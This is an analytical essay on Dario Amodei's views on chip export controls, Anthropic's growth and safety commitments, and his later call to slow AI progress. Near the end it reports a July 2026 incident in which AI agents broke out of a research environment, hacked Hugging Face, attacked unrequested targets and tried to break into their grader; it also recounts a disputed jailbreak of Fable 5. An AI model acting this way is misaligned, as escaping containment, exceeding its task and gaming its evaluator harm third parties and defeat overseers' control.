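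He developed the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. According to Euronews' *Humanity needs to wake up to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says* (2026), a powerful AI could read billions of conversations, find pockets of disloyalty and help stamp them out before they grew. Autocrats could use such systems to "permanently steal" their citizens' freedom.

An elected government with automated enforcers would also need less consent. Chip controls can weaken a foreign autocracy, but they don't prevent abuse at home. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had a US defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude through Palantir, a data company whose tools American immigration officers use to track down migrants. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he objected to authoritarian government wherever it exists, not to Chinese people.

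He also told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's model for national security risks. He said the model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" when asked for hard-to-find information about biological weapons, because it had no blocks at all against producing it. He added that he didn't think current models were literally dangerous in this way yet.

The result mainly concerns DeepSeek's safeguards, and denying the company chips would not add any. It better supports Amodei's direct request that DeepSeek take the risks seriously, and it also supports compulsory testing. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, used Anthropic's evaluations of DeepSeek to argue before a congressional committee that frontier developers should be more transparent.

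### Would the controls backfire?

Nvidia argues that every chip it is not allowed to sell in China creates a customer for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Critics of the controls made similar points after Amodei's essay. One argument, posted on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, was that China would have taken the easy path and stayed dependent on Nvidia if Washington had let it. In a widely shared rebuttal quoted in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese engineer accepted that the controls might delay some breakthroughs but predicted that China would find other routes to the same hardware.

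Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that this was probably right over 10 to 15 years. But he thought the critical period would come in 2026 and 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and called 15 years "an eternity" in AI. Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's, and separate controls on chipmaking equipment would make it hard for China to catch up. Anthropic later noted, in written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had openly acknowledged that a chip shortage was holding China back.

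The case for the controls depends on whether Amodei's timeline is right. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, a stronger Huawei in 2038 is a minor drawback. If it takes until 2040, the United States will have given China a reason to build its own chip industry and gained little from the controls.

Other critics thought the policy would make the world more dangerous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* warned that other countries would see American hostility as aggression, and that Amodei was helping to create the arms race he feared. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected to his framing of the future as a choice between domination by American AI and domination by Chinese AI. It noted that OpenAI was already working with the weapons maker Anduril, and suggested that Americans might start by stopping their own companies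 from militarising AI.

Amodei answered that the race would happen anyway. He told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the American companies, but no authority stands above the United States and China. He supported trying treaties, which he thought might make things 10% safer. Only compelling evidence that AI threatened civilisation would persuade both countries to slow down, and he didn't think anyone had it yet. A country can stay ahead by going faster, but slowing its rival leaves more time for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

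The weak point in Amodei's plan is the six months, because American companies also compete with one another. A lead over China gives them time, but none of them has much reason to spend it on safety unless a law makes all of them do it. Amodei was asking for such laws too, so his plan is consistent, but export controls alone would provide only the time.

The United States might also lose its lead through theft. Anthropic's security standards at the time were not designed to keep out a determined government, and Amodei said that protecting the best models from state spies for two years would be "quite challenging". He thought it possible with help from American counterintelligence and the models themselves. A thief could easily run a stolen model but would find it much harder to build the next one from it. In the long run, Amodei wanted the United States to negotiate an international agreement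 on AI while it was ahead. He was also happy for Chinese customers to rent American models for work such as drug development.

Anthropic also gains if its Chinese rivals are short of chips. The quarrel with Nvidia became personal in the summer of 2025, when Amodei denounced an "outrageous lie" in a dispute with its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). But self-interest does not fully explain his position, since Nvidia later became a major investor in Anthropic and Amodei continued to attack its sales to China.

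### Reversals in Washington

In February 2025 Amodei hoped that American chip export controls would tighten steadily, but over the next few months the Trump administration both tightened and loosened them. In April it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban. It then announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. Amodei had counted on that rule to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. In July the administration agreed to grant licences for the H20.

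By January 2026 the administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. At Davos, Amodei called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as adding that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips.

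Comparing chips to nuclear weapons is much cruder than the argument in his essay. A nuclear weapon has one use, and a single one can destroy a city, whereas chips can run medical models as well as surveillance systems and, by Amodei's own account, become dangerous only in very large numbers. If he is right about powerful AI, selling China a million chips would be a serious strategic mistake, but he had made that case better a year earlier.

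### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign countries, and foreign nationals inside the United States, from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

The administration acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a vulnerability in Fable 5. Officials took the report to Anthropic's leaders and felt dismissed, according to Axios. President Trump told Axios that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned the company in. When asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." By then he had met Amodei at the G7 summit and found him "nice" and "smart", but he did not rule out using emergency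 powers against the company. Anthropic publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*, a podcast episode with the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives an account more favourable to Anthropic. The supposed jailbreak was a request that Fable 5 "fix this code", which led it to find security flaws that an attacker could exploit after several more steps by hand. Mowshowitz said that older models already did this without objection. In this account, an Amazon engineer truthfully answered "yes" on a mandatory form about jailbreaks, a reviewer without technical training became alarmed, and the concern reached the White House. Amodei told officials that it looked like nothing, which they took as a betrayal. When he would not withdraw his best model, they imposed the controls that same day.

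Both accounts agree that Amodei played down the report and that this went badly. They differ on whether the flaw mattered. A model that is good at repairing code will necessarily be good at finding weaknesses in it. Within about a week, the two sides were reportedly working on standards for judging jailbreaks. The episode shows how much discretion export controls give the officials who use them, though it doesn't refute Amodei's argument about chips. The same administration had approved chip sales to China that he thought were reckless.

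### Open models and rented chips

In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 caused another shock by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Like DeepSeek's model, it was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The administration considered acting against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, and Google and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic did not sign, and the White House adviser David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business.

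Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He admitted that a ban would shield his company from competition but said it would do little for security, since criminals would ignore it. Instead he wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He had similarly told ChinaTalk that a model's power matters far more than whether its weights are public.

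Kimi K3 is still a problem for Amodei's argument. Nearly four years after the first controls, a Chinese developer was again close behind, so either the controls were weak or chips mattered less than he thought. Amodei can fairly answer that nobody had tried the strict controls he recommended. Chinese companies could still legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy by using data centres in other countries.

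The Commerce Department moved to close that gap with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The department's announcement (BIS, 2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

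The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. ChinaTechNews' *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) reported that American intelligence officials believe she was gathering information for China, but that nobody has proved this publicly and Nvidia says it has no reason to think its secrets were compromised.

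In early 2025, Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies renting chips than buying them. He told ChinaTalk that a government can cut off rented chips instantly, whereas a buyer can keep using them to train new models. But he also said that rental customers keep any models they have already trained, and that large-scale renting would have to stop before powerful AI arrived. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the rule came too late to affect most models trained in 2026.

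## How did he reconcile selling AI with warning about it?

Amodei appeared on *Hard Fork* the week Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he both presented the new model and warned about where such models were leading.

### The product and the money

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described the new model as the first "hybrid reasoning model" on the market. It could answer almost instantly or, in extended thinking mode, work through a problem step by step and show the user its reasoning. Developers building on Claude could also limit how long it thought. Anthropic charged the same price as for the previous version.

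Anthropic had developed the model with somewhat less focus on competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more on the work businesses use AI for. The biggest gains were in programming. Anthropic also released a preview of Claude Code, which can search a programmer's files, edit them, run tests and submit the result. Anthropic said that in early tests, Claude Code completed tasks in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more.

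Days after the episode, Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $1 billion in December 2024 and grew another 30% in the next two months, according to VentureBeat. The valuation was nearly 50 times annualised revenue, which means investors were betting on the much more capable models that Amodei was warning about.

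### Removing only the dangerous part

On *Hard Fork*, Amodei argued that developers could address AI's risks surgically, without losing much of its benefit. He said the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers only threats to very many lives, which leaves out most of the everyday faults people complain about in chatbots.

Ten days later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he explained that Anthropic would stop its models from helping with a "very narrow range of dangerous tasks" and leave the rest of the product alone, so that it could still sell them. He admitted that this was not straightforward, because a model has to distinguish a virology student from someone who only claims to be one. Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave his view some support. The company said the model refused harmless requests 45% less often than its predecessor, and customers prefer a model that refuses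 more precisely.

The method is suited to blocking misuse, because dangerous requests are rare and fairly easy to describe. It is less useful against a model that behaves badly on its own, because there is no dangerous request to block. Amodei acknowledged this gap on the show, saying that Anthropic had a plan for making models safe, but not one that would work reliably yet. At the Council he said that developers don't really know what a model can do until a million people are using it. He compared testing it beforehand to trying to guarantee that a particular person will never behave badly in a particular way.

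### Would rivals copy a careful company?

If nobody can guarantee that the models are safe, a company that worries about them needs a reason to build them. Amodei's reason is that a careful company at the frontier can change how its competitors behave, which he calls a "race to the top". Michael Froman, the Council's president, asked him what he would tell a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was "all marketing". Amodei gave several examples:

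- Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race.
- It paid for research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, for four years with no commercial return, and published the results.
- It developed constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles that outsiders can read.
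- It published the first responsible scaling policy, and he said the other companies followed within months.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic would give up money, since the company may have missed out on the success that ChatGPT had. But the delay didn't prevent the race. The scaling policy is a better example of influence because rivals adopted similar plans, though governments were pressing them to do so as well. A company also gives up much less by publishing a policy than by holding back a product because of one.

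Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how the influence works. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He acknowledged a "real tension" in the strategy because it works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

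Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so Amodei's claim that the company lowers the overall risk is very hard to test. Influence on competitors could also raise the risk, because companies that copy the leader's promises may also copy its decision to drop them.

### Marketing, capture and control

In January 2026, Quartz said Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* might be sincere, but called its timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic had released an update to Claude the same day. A harsher criticism is that warning about a product's immense power is a way of advertising it.

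Amodei rejects the idea that public fear of AI is a marketing problem. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that people worry because they correctly see that AI's risks are real. That August, the investor Gavin Baker accused him of turning Americans against AI with his warnings and making it harder to build data centres. Amodei instead blamed a "crisis of trust", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

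If Baker is right, the warnings are bad advertising for the industry, though they could still help Anthropic within it. Amodei can't wholly deny the charge, because his own theory depends on safety attracting staff or customers. Otherwise, rivals would have no commercial reason to copy it. The better test of his sincerity is whether Anthropic keeps its safety practices when they cost more than they bring in.

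David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He says Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open models. Sacks compared the regulator Amodei wanted to the DMV, the American state offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval while China went ahead. Fortune reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had earlier made a similar accusation when Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that used AI.

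Amodei answered that he tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. His best example is SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. Kahn largely agreed with him, noting that more than 3,000 restaurants in San Francisco still compete even though they have to follow many safety rules.

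The exemption is a good answer for small start-ups. It does less for a company that is catching up with Anthropic, because the rules would begin to apply just as that company became a serious competitor. A company with large revenues could also afford compulsory testing more easily. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing. His rules may not be meant to entrench anyone, but they would do little to counter that tendency.

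In his quarrel with Jensen Huang, Amodei denounced as an "outrageous lie" the accusation that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. He insisted in a July 2025 podcast that he had never said anything like it, Lichtenberg reported. He explained his anger by talking about his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next few years. He argued that someone with that history does not need to hear about the benefits of technology from people who call him a doomer.

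The accusation returned in August 2026, when Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. The public evidence mostly supports Amodei. A race to the top makes sense only if other companies can build AI safely too, and in June he had written that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. But his strategy requires Anthropic to stay at or near the front, and outsiders can't easily distinguish that aim from ordinary ambition.

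### Were his remedies too weak?

Shakeel Hashim accepted Amodei's warnings but attacked the accompanying proposals in *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, published in Transformer in early 2026. Amodei wanted to begin with transparency laws, use them to gather evidence, and pass stricter rules later, but he also thought powerful AI was one or two years away. Hashim noted that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, a fairly light law, and saw no reason to expect stricter ones in under a year. He added that Anthropic had helped weaken earlier bills and was taking investment from undemocratic countries of the kind Amodei warned about.

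Amodei replied in his June essay that transparency had been "all that was possible" while the dangers were still hypothetical, and that rules written too early might miss the real risks. He said Anthropic had seen this with its RSP, where under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance work could go to things that turned out to matter very little.

In the same essay, Amodei moved much closer to Hashim's position. He now wanted the United States to treat the most capable models somewhat like aircraft. Independent testers would examine them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any model that failed. Amodei said the evidence had changed, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview. That is a fair reason to change policy, but he had expected such evidence soon, and Hashim had argued that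 governments would need the laws ready by then.

### Growth and a dropped promise

Amodei described the financial pressure himself in January 2026. AI was such a "glittering prize", he wrote in a passage quoted by Axios, that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain it at all. Anthropic was winning a large share of the prize:

| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Around the interview, early 2025 | About $1.3 billion | $61.5 billion |
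| October 2025 | $7 billion | |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | $965 billion |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | |
| November 2026 | | About $1.5 trillion |

The May 2026 figures come from Anthropic (2026), and the August figure comes from a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering ever on 19 November. The offering and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

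This growth is consistent with what Amodei said in 2025, since he had always wanted Anthropic at the frontier, but it makes restraint more expensive. At the August rate, the company took in more than $5 billion a month, about four times its annualised revenue at the time of the interview. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, but Hashim had warned that going public would weaken the company's governance.

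Amodei told the Council in March 2025 that Anthropic's commitments had held up well so far, "fingers crossed". In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision its critics cite in Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Amodei's point about rigid lists explains why a company might revise its tests. It is a weaker reason to give up a promise to stop, which was the part of the policy most likely to put Anthropic at a disadvantage. A better defence is that pausing alone would let less careful rivals move ahead, though Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise.

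Anthropic has since argued for restraint that would bind its competitors too. In June 2026, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, called for a way to let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause AI development together, Quartz reported.

Clark and Favaro warned that AI was already speeding up AI development and might soon be able to design its own successors, according to Quartz. In November Amodei still wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on what Anthropic believes, so outsiders would find it hard to hold the company to it.

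### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the flotation, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

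The signatories agree on little else. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the danger of superintelligence is extreme, while Guillaume Verdon is a leading advocate of building AI faster. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also signed. Their range of views makes it harder to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but it would also make it hard for them to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

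The charge about weakened pledges is the best supported, because of the February decision. The charge about lobbying is the weakest, given the exemptions for smaller companies. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are in the race too, and singles Anthropic out for trading on a reputation for safety. Amodei could accept that his company is not safe in any absolute sense. He has claimed only that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, and the statement doesn't address that comparison.

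### From surgery to slowing down

In the July 2025 podcast, Amodei complained about people calling him a doomer and saying, "He wants to slow things down." Fourteen months later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said less severe incidents had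 happened at Anthropic too.

The surgical approach of 2025 suits neither problem. A filter can block a question about nerve gas, but the agents misbehaved while carrying out a task. Preventing that requires the reliable method of making models safe that Amodei had said Anthropic lacked. He now wanted time to find one. He still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He argued that current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong.

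His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has begun working with such evaluators. In November he outlined a law that would add a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

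Amodei still holds much of his 2025 position. He opposes a pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", and wants Anthropic to lead, export controls to stay and the benefits to arrive soon. But he no longer believes that companies can handle the risks with little effect on the speed of development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A leader does gain if everyone slows down equally. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably, which they had little reason to do if the plan simply protected Anthropic. Amodei largely shares Karpf's wider view that the industry should not be left to police itself, since most of his plan depends on governments.

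Others thought he had not gone far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the November essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wanted developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

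Amodei's estimate of the time needed to make AI systems safe seems to have grown. In early 2025 he talked of using six months of a two-year lead over China for this work. By September 2026 he hoped for an extra year or two. He has not explained why that would be enough. If Lifland is right that it isn't, a slowdown by the United States and its allies alone would not solve the problem.
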